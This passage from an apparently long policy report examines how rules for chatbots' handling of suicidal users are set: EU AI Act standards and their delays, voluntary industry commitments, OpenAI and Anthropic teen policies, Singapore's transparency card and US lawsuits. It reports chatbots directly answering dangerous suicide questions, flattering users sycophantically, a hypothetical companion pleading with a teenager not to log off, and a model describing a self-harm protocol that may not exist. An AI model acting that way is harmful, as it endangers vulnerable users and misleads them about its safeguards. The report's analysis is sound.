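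Numerical standards are not inherently authoritarian. A limit of one harmful reply in 10,000 risky conversations would be just as easy to check in Colorado as in China. But numbers make any list of forbidden content easier to enforce, including a bad one, so it matters who writes the list and whether people can challenge it. In Colorado, parents, companies and privacy groups could criticise the draft in public, and a court could strike down a rule that restricted too much speech.

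Neither method would reliably have caught the failure in GPT-5.1, which directly answered one of the six most dangerous questions about suicide 81% of the time. Under the Chinese standard, a provider might never ask that question, and could pass even if it did. Under Colorado's draft, an operator that found the problem and didn't fix it would struggle to defend its measures as reasonable, but one that ran a modest set of realistic tests and never found it could argue that they were. To catch the failure, a regulator would need to require many varied questions about suicide and set a separate, strict pass mark for them.

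## Why are Europe's technical standards for AI late?

The European Union's AI Act sets broad requirements, and expert committees at private standards bodies were supposed to turn these into technical standards before companies had to comply. The committees missed two deadlines in 2025. They had been given two years for work that normally takes about six, and their early drafts had serious gaps. By early December 2026, only one of the requested standards appeared to have legal effect.

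The delay matters less for ordinary chatbots, because the standards mostly concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Even a complete set would not specify what a chatbot should say to a suicidal user.

### From a law to a presumption

EU legislators have regulated products this way since 1985, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For AI, the method has six steps:

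1. Legislators write "essential requirements" into a law. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy.
2. The Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards that fill in the details.
3. Their joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, writes drafts. Commission officials attend and advise, but they cannot vote.
4. The public can comment on each draft, and CEN and CENELEC's national members vote on it.
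5. The Commission checks whether the finished standard covers the legal requirement. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard with legal effect.
6. A company that follows the cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", so authorities assume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers.

A company may ignore the standard, but it then has to show in some other way that its system is accurate enough, so following the standard is usually safer. Colorado's draft rules give operators no such assurance.

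### Two missed deadlines

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They missed that deadline. The Commission revised the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts who would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the standards ready by the end of 2026. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the boards also allowed a draft to go straight to publication after a positive vote at the public comment stage. Normally there is a second, formal vote.

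Legislators then postponed the AI Act's own deadlines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the delayed standards as one reason for amending the Act, along with delays in setting up national authorities. Most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

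| Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Published by July 2026, cited on 14 October |
| Logging, or automatic records of what a system does (prEN 18229-1) | Draft |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Draft |
| Risk management | In development |
| Conformity assessment | In development |

The table lists only some of the work. The European Parliament's researchers reported in October that everything except the quality management standard was still in development, and no more standards seem to have been cited since.

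CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the finished standard as requirements and guidance for setting up, running and maintaining a quality management system, so it regulates how a company organises its work. It was probably one of the easier standards to finish, because nobody had to agree on how often an AI system may fail. The Commission cited it through an implementing decision, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

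Even this standard needed new work. The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard from 2023, but rejected it because it treats risk differently from the AI Act. ISO standards generally define risk in relation to an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights.

### Why the experts needed longer

The timetable was unrealistic from the start. In October 2026, the Commission put the average time for setting a European standard at six years. At that pace, the standards it requested in May 2023 would be ready in 2029. Legislators were also still negotiating the AI Act when the Commission sent the request. The final text did not appear until July 2024, so the experts spent their first year working from a law that could still change.

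The procedure is slow because it aims for consensus. Experts from many countries have to agree before the national bodies vote, and a company that dislikes a strict requirement can argue against it at every stage. The work also requires people who understand AI, EU law and how to write standards. Few people understand all three, and CEN and CENELEC staffed their emergency drafting group with experts already active on the committee.

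A shortage of time and people only partly explains the delay. When about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

The dispute over detail is the hardest to resolve. The Commission's checklist requires a standard to leave no room for arbitrary choices and to contain tests that other people can reproduce. "Test the system regularly for bias" would fail the checklist. A requirement that a program's error rates for men and women differ by no more than two percentage points on 10,000 job applications would do much better, but it makes little sense for software that controls a power grid, which the same standards also have to cover.

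Sometimes a standard needs a test that does not exist yet. Researchers still disagree about how to measure the safety of a chatbot's replies, and many other AI systems have similar problems. A committee can vote to choose between two established tests, but voting doesn't help when no reliable test exists.

The AI Act also requires more of standards than older product laws did. An engineer can measure whether a lift cable will hold a given weight, but measurement alone can't establish whether an exam-scoring program respects pupils' right to equal treatment. That depends partly on which differences between pupils are justified, which legislators and judges normally decide. The European Commission acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that bringing fundamental rights into product safety standards was a new challenge.

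The European consumer organisation BEUC goes further in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), arguing that EU law should not use standards to define fundamental rights or ethical values at all. That would remove some of the most difficult arguments from the committee only if legislators settled those questions themselves, which they have not done.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, blames the law, which she thinks demands too much of high-risk systems. She thinks legislators only put off the problem by postponing the duties. The postponement gives the committee a more realistic schedule, but if Raposo is right about the demands, companies will face the same problem in December 2027.

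### Which parts of the Act reach an ordinary chatbot?

The European Commission's revised request covers only high-risk systems. *AI Act*, the Commission's official overview, lists scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets a loan among the high-risk uses, but not ordinary conversation. A chatbot could still qualify if it has a listed use. One that marks exams probably would, and a companion that infers sadness from a user's voice might, because emotion recognition is on the list.

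Other parts of the Act apply to ordinary chatbots.

| Part of the Act | In force | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people | February 2025 | Do not offer or use such a system | When persuasion becomes manipulation |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Document the model and, for the most powerful ones, assess and reduce large-scale risks | How much risk is acceptable |
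| Article 50, duty to disclose AI | August 2026 | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | Whether to repeat the notice in a long conversation |
| Ban on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Do not offer a system meant to produce them, or one without adequate safeguards | How often a safeguard may fail |

The disclosure duty is the easiest to build and check. The amendment did not postpone it, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Users must receive the notice by their first interaction.

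The ban on manipulation is narrow, so it may not protect a vulnerable user. It covers only techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive, or that influence people subliminally. The technique must also appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers people at risk because of their age, a disability, or their social or economic situation, and it has the same harm requirement.

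A companion chatbot might plead with a lonely 15-year-old not to log off. Colorado's draft rules would require the operator to test for this. In Europe, an authority would have to show that the pleading distorted the child's behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm. That case is plausible if the child stops sleeping, but much harder to prove if the child is only upset.

The ban mostly doesn't cover careless replies. A chatbot that answers the question about the rope by suggesting hardware stores does not manipulate anyone, and neither did GPT-5.1 when it directly answered one of the most dangerous questions about suicide. A behavioural standard would need to cover these failures.

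The newest ban shows that EU legislators can be more specific about safeguards. It covers systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of real people without their consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. An image-generating chatbot may break the ban even if nobody designed it for that purpose, provided such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. The regulation's introduction lists safeguards such as refusal training, filters and ways for users to report misuse. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood.

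An engineer can work from that list, but "reproducible" is hard to apply to a program that may answer the same request differently each time. If a chatbot refuses a request 99 times and complies once, an inspector could call the failure reproducible because it will probably happen again in the next few hundred attempts, while the company could disagree because nobody can make it happen on demand. The introduction does not give a number of attempts or a maximum failure rate.

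Which regulator supervises a chatbot depends on who built its model. According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the amendment clarifies that the Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions such as banking and law enforcement. That would generally put ChatGPT and Gemini under the AI Office. A national authority would normally supervise a small companion app that uses another company's model, and some countries were late in setting up their authorities.

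### The Code of Practice

The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. Instead, it points companies to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025 after less than a year of drafting. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office, many of them academics, led the work, and about 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment. The drafters finished much sooner than JTC 21 partly because they did not need agreement from national standards bodies.

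The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter covers the use of protected works in training. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most powerful models. A company following it writes a risk framework, tests the model, decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, and reports serious incidents to the AI Office.

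Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the whole code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the law and find their own way to show that they do.

The code addresses chatbots and self-harm less than its title suggests. Companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation here mainly means strategically influencing large populations or important decision-makers. A company could therefore assess all four risks thoroughly without examining how its model responds to an individual teenager in despair.

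The reporting duty is more useful. If a signatory learns that one of its most powerful models was involved in a person's death, it generally has to send the AI Office a first report within ten days. These reports could alert officials to a pattern of suicides, although a company may never learn that a user who stopped writing has died. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

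The code was quicker to produce than a harmonised standard, but only the standard gives a presumption of conformity. A signatory that does everything in the code has a good argument that it complied, but no legal presumption. Because each company chooses its own acceptable level of risk, two signatories can follow the same code and release models with very different failure rates. In 2023, NIST's framework also let American companies choose their own level of risk.

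### Who writes the standards, and who can read them?

If a standard gives companies a legal advantage, it matters who writes it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Yet CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and the public cannot easily find out who the experts on JTC 21 work for.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of the committee and classed 55% of them as representing companies or consultancies, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The Commission cites a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. These figures contradict each other if they describe the same people in the same categories. But a self-employed consultant might count as corporate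 in one and independent in the other, and some experts may not have answered the questionnaire. Publishing the members' affiliations would let outsiders check the figures.

Some of the committee's leaders come from outside large technology companies. A small-business association chairs the working group responsible for the quality management standard, and a trade union confederation leads a group on inclusiveness. The EU also pays the consumer association ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds. But groups like these report that the cost and length of the process make it hard to take part, whereas a large AI company can afford to send someone to every meeting for years.

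In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and the minutes of one working group. The Commission replied that it did not hold these documents. CEN and CENELEC's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and their rules restrict working documents to participating organisations.

The group complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. In April 2026, she decided that her staff needed to meet Commission officials to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness (Anjinho, 2026). She closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, according to the record published with the European Commission's reply (2026). Two days later, her office published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), which called for change.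 Together, these suggest that the Commission had broadly followed the existing rules, but that she thought it should do more.

The Commission argues that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would be unsuitable, because they would exclude companies that make AI systems and deprive the committee of their knowledge. This is a good reason to let those companies take part, but not to keep their names secret, since requiring experts to disclose their employers would exclude nobody.

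Public access to the texts is a related problem. In 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission interprets the ruling as applying to a standard only after the Commission has cited it, so drafts and minutes can stay confidential. The public can comment on a draft at the enquiry stage, but a copy may be expensive. The German standards body DIN (2026) listed the draft of EN 18286 at prices starting from €149.80.

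Openness about who writes a standard matters most when the standard contains a value judgement, and less when it settles a technical detail such as the format of a log file. If a committee one day decides how many harmful replies a chatbot may give, parents will reasonably want to know whether its members worked for chatbot companies.

### Would a faster process help?

On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed changing the rules for all European standards. It wants to cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would set clearer deadlines, allow wider use of specifications from outside the official system, and let other standards organisations contribute. Companies could also use interim results to help show that they comply with the law.

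A four-year process that began in May 2023 would have ended in May 2027, too late for the AI Act's original deadline but about seven months before the new one. Chatbots' test results can change sharply from one version to the next, so a standard that took four years to develop and addressed particular weaknesses could be out of date before publication. A standard that required a regularly updated test would stay useful for longer.

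The proposal would also clarify when the Commission may use "common specifications". The Commission can adopt these itself when the standards bodies deliver nothing or something inadequate, according to *Omnibus packages* from KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standard-setting. *Common Specifications*, from the Swedish trade board Kommerskollegium, warns that using them more widely before the main reform could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. The small-business association SMEunited fears that the reform would reduce small businesses' role in standard-setting to supporting EU legislation, according to EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026).

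The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write common specifications for the AI Act. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate, and that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

None of these changes would by itself produce a standard for how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal user. A harmonised standard supplies the technical details of a requirement that legislators have already written, and the AI Act has no requirement about how ordinary chatbots should respond to these users. Legislators would have to add one before the Commission could ask CEN and CENELEC for a standard.

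## Can companies agree on the details among themselves?

Companies can agree on details without waiting for a law or a European committee, and on a few they already do the same thing. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both use a supplier called ThroughLine to direct users in crisis to helplines. But they differ on whether teenagers should use their chatbots. When AI companies made joint promises in 2023, much of the wording was too vague for anyone to prove that a company had broken them.

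### What companies know and what they want

The best argument for leaving the details to companies is that they know the most, since only a chatbot's operator has its conversations with users. For example, Stamatis and colleagues were able to check 20,000 conversations for missed signs of self-harm because most of them worked for the company behind the chatbot.

Companies can also change a rule quickly. OpenAI published its principles for teenagers in December 2025 and had a stricter version by August 2026, whereas a European standard takes about six years on average.

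One company's work can spread without negotiation. In March 2026, OpenAI released teen safety policies for other developers and described them in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). The policies are prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, a safety model that developers can download and use to classify messages. A small developer with no clinicians on staff could start from these policies instead of writing its own.

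Companies find it harder to agree on a common rule, because everyone must consent to it, so it can be no stricter than the most reluctant company will accept. A company can also lose users by adopting a safety measure. Suppose two companion apps have ten million users each. If only one introduced a one-hour limit on sessions, two million of its users would move to the other. If both did, each might lose only 200,000 people, who would give up companion apps.

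Two companies that cared about safety might both accept the smaller loss. But each would gain users by letting the other go first, or by quietly dropping the limit later. The agreement therefore needs someone who can detect and punish cheating, which voluntary agreements usually lack.

The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that voluntary commitments by social media companies were "largely ineffective" at addressing harms. For AI companies, the clearest evidence of whether such commitments work comes from the promises they made to the White House in 2023.

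### Did companies keep their White House promises?

Fifteen companies made the eight commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had kept the commitments.

The text of the eight commitments gave no criteria for judging whether a company had kept them, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders try to make its models misbehave. Two researchers separately scored what each company had published by the end of 2024, giving a point only when they found enough evidence. The whole team discussed their disagreements.

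OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke a promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. This matters most for the promise to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a model, from theft. Eleven companies scored zero on it and the average was 17%, but a company with excellent security might keep the details secret to avoid helping thieves. Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for the low scores on rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, where half of the companies scored zero, because a reward encourages few reports unless outsiders know about it.

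Some of the high scores are also misleading. Companies averaged 92% on the commitment to label AI-generated audio and images, but half of them passed automatically because they did not make models that produce either. Companies might have done other things they promised even without the commitments. All 16 reported what their models could do, for instance, but this also helps advertise the models.

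The scores barely measure how a chatbot treats a person in trouble. The most relevant indicator was whether the company took steps to protect children, which was worth one point out of 30. Meta earned the point for working with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, because the White House text did not explain what protecting children involved.

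The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 decisions, and Wang and colleagues name the vague wording as a main cause. They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest that companies report on their progress, perhaps after six months.

A company could then turn a promise to protect children into a promise to publish how often, when a simulated teenager hints at suicide, its chatbot asks whether they are safe. Outsiders could tell if the company broke this promise, which would make it more useful to parents but would probably also make companies less willing to sign it.

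### What four companies say about themselves

Aaronson and Moreno (2026), in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, checked whether OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek describe their own practices consistently. They read the companies' websites, terms of use and technical documents, then asked an older and a newer model from each company five questions, including what protocol the chatbot follows if a user expresses thoughts of self-harm.

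The answers often didn't match the documents. In December 2025, the researchers found no self-harm policy on xAI's website. Yet xAI's Grok 4 replied that when the risk is "genuine and imminent", it follows a specific protocol "every single time", which includes giving crisis resources and offering to stay and talk. DeepSeek's website had a self-harm policy, but its newer model mostly discussed how other companies' chatbots handle such conversations.

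OpenAI's two models gave conflicting answers about privacy. GPT-4o replied that OpenAI trains on conversations only if users opt in, and GPT-5 replied that it may do so unless they opt out.

A chatbot's description of its own protocol is weak evidence, because the model may describe a plausible procedure that doesn't exist. Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge that chatbots are not designed to give verified information about themselves, but still see the newer models' more specific answers as a sign that developers respond to users' concerns.

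That may be true, but newer models were also trained on newer text, which contains a lot about how chatbots should treat suicidal users. DeepSeek's newer model even mentioned California's law on companion chatbots. Sending a chatbot the kind of message a suicidal user might write, as Cantor and colleagues did, is more informative than asking it about its policy.

The review of websites and documents provides firmer evidence. None of the four companies' websites named anyone accountable for responsible AI, and their technical documents contained little about protecting individual users. The researchers judged that Google and OpenAI do more for users' rights and welfare than xAI and DeepSeek, but could not tell whether those efforts work. They want governments to require annual independent evaluations and to make each company appoint someone to respond to users' documented concerns.

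### A teenager in distress

The rules companies publish for their models allow a closer comparison. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot late at night that they have been cutting themselves, that the chatbot is the only one who cares, and that nobody must tell their mother.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the chatbot | Teenagers from 13, in a separate version | Adults only |
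| Response to self-harm | Encourage the teenager to seek trusted support offline; if the risk is imminent, urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line | Respond with empathy, suggest trained helpers and trusted people, and show a banner with crisis services |
| Parents | May receive an alert if the accounts are linked | No alert in the self-harm protocol |
| The chatbot's feelings | It must not imply to a teenager that it has any | The company is unsure whether its model is conscious |

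OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles that put a teenager's safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals. They also call for extra care when a teenager asks the chatbot to keep unsafe behaviour secret. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the stricter version, under which the chatbot should not encourage emotional dependence. So ChatGPT should presumably decline to be the 15-year-old's only confidant and encourage them to talk to a trusted adult.

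Anthropic requires users of its website to be at least 18, so under its rules this conversation should not take place. If it did, the company's self-harm protocol would apply. The protocol does not include an error rate for the systems that detect signs of distress.

In practice, the two chatbots may give the teenager similar replies. Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tested Claude with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. When testers signalled a crisis, Claude showed crisis resources and did not drop the subject, even when they tried to change it. In one conversation, Claude asked whether the tester had talked to a parent, a doctor or a counsellor.

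The companies would still have trouble writing a joint standard. One that required a special version for teenagers would be of little use to a company that bans them, and one that banned teenagers would end ChatGPT for Teens. Both policies are defensible. A ban keeps many children away, but a teenager who gets past it will presumably use a product designed for adults. OpenAI's teen version has more protections, but by offering it, OpenAI invites teenagers to use a chatbot.

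The companies also disagree about how far to rely on rules. Anthropic generally prefers to train its model to use good judgment. Its constitution gives the example of a rule to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations. Anthropic fears that a model that learned to follow this rule even when it did the user no good might come to care more about covering itself than about helping the person.

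This concern is reasonable because an unwanted referral can drive a user away. But an inspector can easily count referrals, while Anthropic concedes that judgment is harder to evaluate. OpenAI is firmer on this point and, in its spec, instructs the chatbot to always advise a user in imminent danger to get help immediately.

Companies would also differ on how to respond to the 15-year-old's remark that only the chatbot cares. OpenAI tells ChatGPT not to imply to teenagers that it has feelings, while Anthropic wants Claude to act from "genuine care" and leaves open whether Claude might be conscious. A joint standard would have to specify how a chatbot should answer a lonely user who asks whether it cares about them.

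OpenAI has begun publishing results from teen-specific tests in its system cards, the reports that accompany its models. The tests cover difficult cases involving self-harm, eating disorders and other sensitive subjects. If other companies published results from the same tests, parents could compare chatbots even without a joint standard.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, mostly deals with keeping AI under human control. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks such control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft's models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. These rules matter for an AI agent with access to a company's computers, but they do not help determine what a chatbot should say to the 15-year-old.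 Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) separately mentions policies for managing risks in sensitive interactions between people and AI. Those policies would be more relevant to compare with OpenAI's principles for teenagers.

### What does an ISO certificate show?

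A company can also hire an outside auditor to certify that it follows ISO/IEC 42001, the voluntary standard for AI management systems. The auditor might ask to see the company's assessment of self-harm risks, the name of the person responsible for them, and evidence that staff dealt with the last problem they found.

A company could produce all of these and still have a chatbot that answers the question about the rope with a list of hardware stores. The standard sets no limit on harmful replies, so the certificate shows only that the company has a system for managing risks and follows it.

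That is still useful, because a company that has put somebody in charge of a risk is more likely to notice when its safeguards fail. None of the websites that Aaronson and Moreno examined identified that person to users. The certificate may also cover only some of the company's products, so a buyer should check which ones.

### Helping to write the law

Companies can also try to get the details they want into legislation. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but they differed from it in ways that critics thought favoured the industry:

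- Five of the six exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could have covered popular products from Google and Meta.
- They limited victims' ability to sue, and the most restrictive bills left enforcement entirely to the state's attorney general.
- They carefully defined when a company had to apply the extra rules for children. Arizona's applied only to account holders who were minors, so a child who used a chatbot without an account might not have been protected.

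Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing. The bills' similar wording suggests some coordination but does not prove that Google wrote them. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors responded to Transformer's questions about the company's role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see".

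The industry has a reasonable objection to the rules for minors in Hawaii's bill, which Bagchi warned could push companies to verify ages or collect too much data about users' behaviour. The exemption for chatbots inside other services is much harder to defend, because a teenager may confide in a chatbot inside a messaging app as readily as in a standalone one. All these states except Arizona now appear to have chatbot laws, though not necessarily with the exceptions Transformer described.

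Companies sometimes ask for stricter rules too. In *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots*, OpenAI urges policymakers to require age assurance and safety policies for users under 18. Such a law would stop competitors from attracting users by leaving out these protections. It would also cost OpenAI relatively little, since it already has both, while a small competitor might struggle to pay for them.

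### When agreement may be illegal

Competition law also limits what companies can agree on. If competitors agree to hold back a product or make it worse, customers may lose the benefits of competition, even if the companies say they are acting for safety.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

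The suit concerns the pace of AI development, so it doesn't directly threaten a standard for what chatbots say. The legal risk of such a standard would depend on what the companies agreed. Sharing a list of working helplines or a test for recognising suicidal messages seems unlikely to harm customers. But if companies agreed not to offer companion chatbots to teenagers, they would be removing a product from the market, and a court might ask whether they wanted to protect children or to avoid competing for them. The risk of agreeing on a one-hour limit for sessions would be somewhere between the two.

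A broad exemption from competition law would remove this risk, but it could also protect agreements that mainly benefit the companies. Guidance from regulators seems better for chatbots because it could allow joint safety tests without a broad exemption.

Companies can avoid much of the legal risk by publishing their rules and letting competitors decide separately whether to copy them. OpenAI's teen policies for other developers work this way.

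### Singapore's information card

A government can also design a common format and let each company fill in its own promises. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) did this with voluntary guidelines it published on 20 July 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore new transparency guidelines for generative AI chatbots* (2026). Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the many organisations that gave feedback or joined consultations.

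IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* ask operators to publish an information card, which works rather like the label on a medicine. It should answer four questions:

1. What can the chatbot do, and what can it not do?
2. How reliable and safe is it?
3. What happens to users' data?
4. How can users report a problem?

Each answer needs at least one concrete statement that users can act on, so "we take safety seriously" is not enough. The operator should also show a short safety statement and a link to the card before a user's first conversation. The operator should update the card when the chatbot's abilities or safety change in a way that matters to users, as they could with a new underlying model or a major revision of the filters.

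For companion chatbots, IMDA suggests that operators explain how the chatbot responds to distress and thoughts of self-harm, and how they know that their safeguards work. A parent would find this useful, but an operator could meet the recommended minimum for the safety question by warning that the chatbot makes factual errors, without mentioning suicide. Operators can also describe their testing in words instead of publishing test scores.

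IMDA considers universal safety thresholds impractical because risks vary so much between chatbots. It wants companies at least to state their own commitments, so that the public can judge companies against them. Specific promises are easier to check than general assurances, but this approach can reward companies for promising little. For example, a promise to show a helpline when a user mentions suicide is easier to keep than a promise to recognise indirect signs of suicide risk.

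The card will be most useful if many companies adopt it, because users could then compare chatbots. Google and Meta are among the companies that intend to refer to the guidelines over the next six to 12 months, according to the trade publication Marketing-Interactive. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), records that a member of parliament, Cassandra Lee, asked in September whether the government was considering compulsory disclosures for sensitive uses of AI, such as those involving children. A compulsory card would require even the least careful operators to disclose something, but they could still choose how much to promise.

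## Do lawsuits set the standard where the rules are silent?

A company can't choose the standard that a jury applies when a family sues, however modest the company's own promises are. In the United States, families and state attorneys general have filed dozens of lawsuits over what chatbots told people in distress. These suits have put pressure on companies, but as of early December 2026, no trial appears to have decided how a careful company's chatbot should treat a suicidal user, so the suits haven't yet given engineers a rule to follow.

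### What does a court ask?

Negligence is carelessness that injures somebody. The person suing must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and that this caused the harm. Negligence law therefore in effect requires companies to take reasonable measures even where no statute does, and a jury decides what counts as reasonable.

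In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. A careful person takes a precaution if its burden, *B*, is smaller than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose an operator could spend $5 million a year on more people to review flagged conversations, and they would prevent one death every two years. If a death counts as a loss of $13 million, roughly the figure that US agencies use, the reviewers would prevent $6.5 million in losses a year, and a careful operator would hire them. If they prevented only one death every four years, they would prevent $3.25 million in losses a year, and the formula would not require hiring them. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth for a real chatbot, and jurors rarely do this calculation. The burden also includes any harm the precaution does, such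 as mistaken alerts to parents.

Product liability depends more on the product than on the company's conduct. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. To apply the second test, a jury considers whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and whether it would have made the product worse.

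A chatbot's design includes its training, memory, filters and thresholds. In a memorandum filed in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), plaintiffs call several features of ChatGPT defective, including human-like mannerisms, a memory that stores intimate details, and sycophancy that affirms whatever the user feels.

A user who has lost their job asks the question about the rope. If the chatbot suggested hardware stores and the user died, four different legal claims could follow.

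| Claim | What the family would have to show, besides causation | Possible argument |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company was less careful than a reasonable one | It never tested indirect hints of suicide |
| Defective design | The chatbot was less safe than users expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits | A competitor's detector would have connected the lost job with the rope |
| Failure to warn | The company did not warn of a risk it knew or should have known about | It knew that its safeguards missed hints and told nobody |
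| Deceptive practices | The company misled people | It advertised the chatbot as safe for teenagers |

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had spent months talking to chatbot characters, mostly based on *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleged that some of the conversations were sexual, that many characters insisted they were real people, and that the app did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for 12-year-olds.

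On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she did not find that the company had done anything wrong. But several of her rulings matter for other chatbots.

She held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the company had released an app that created a foreseeable risk and could control that risk. She also treated the app as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A missing age check is a defect in the app, but a character's remark about suicide is harder to classify.

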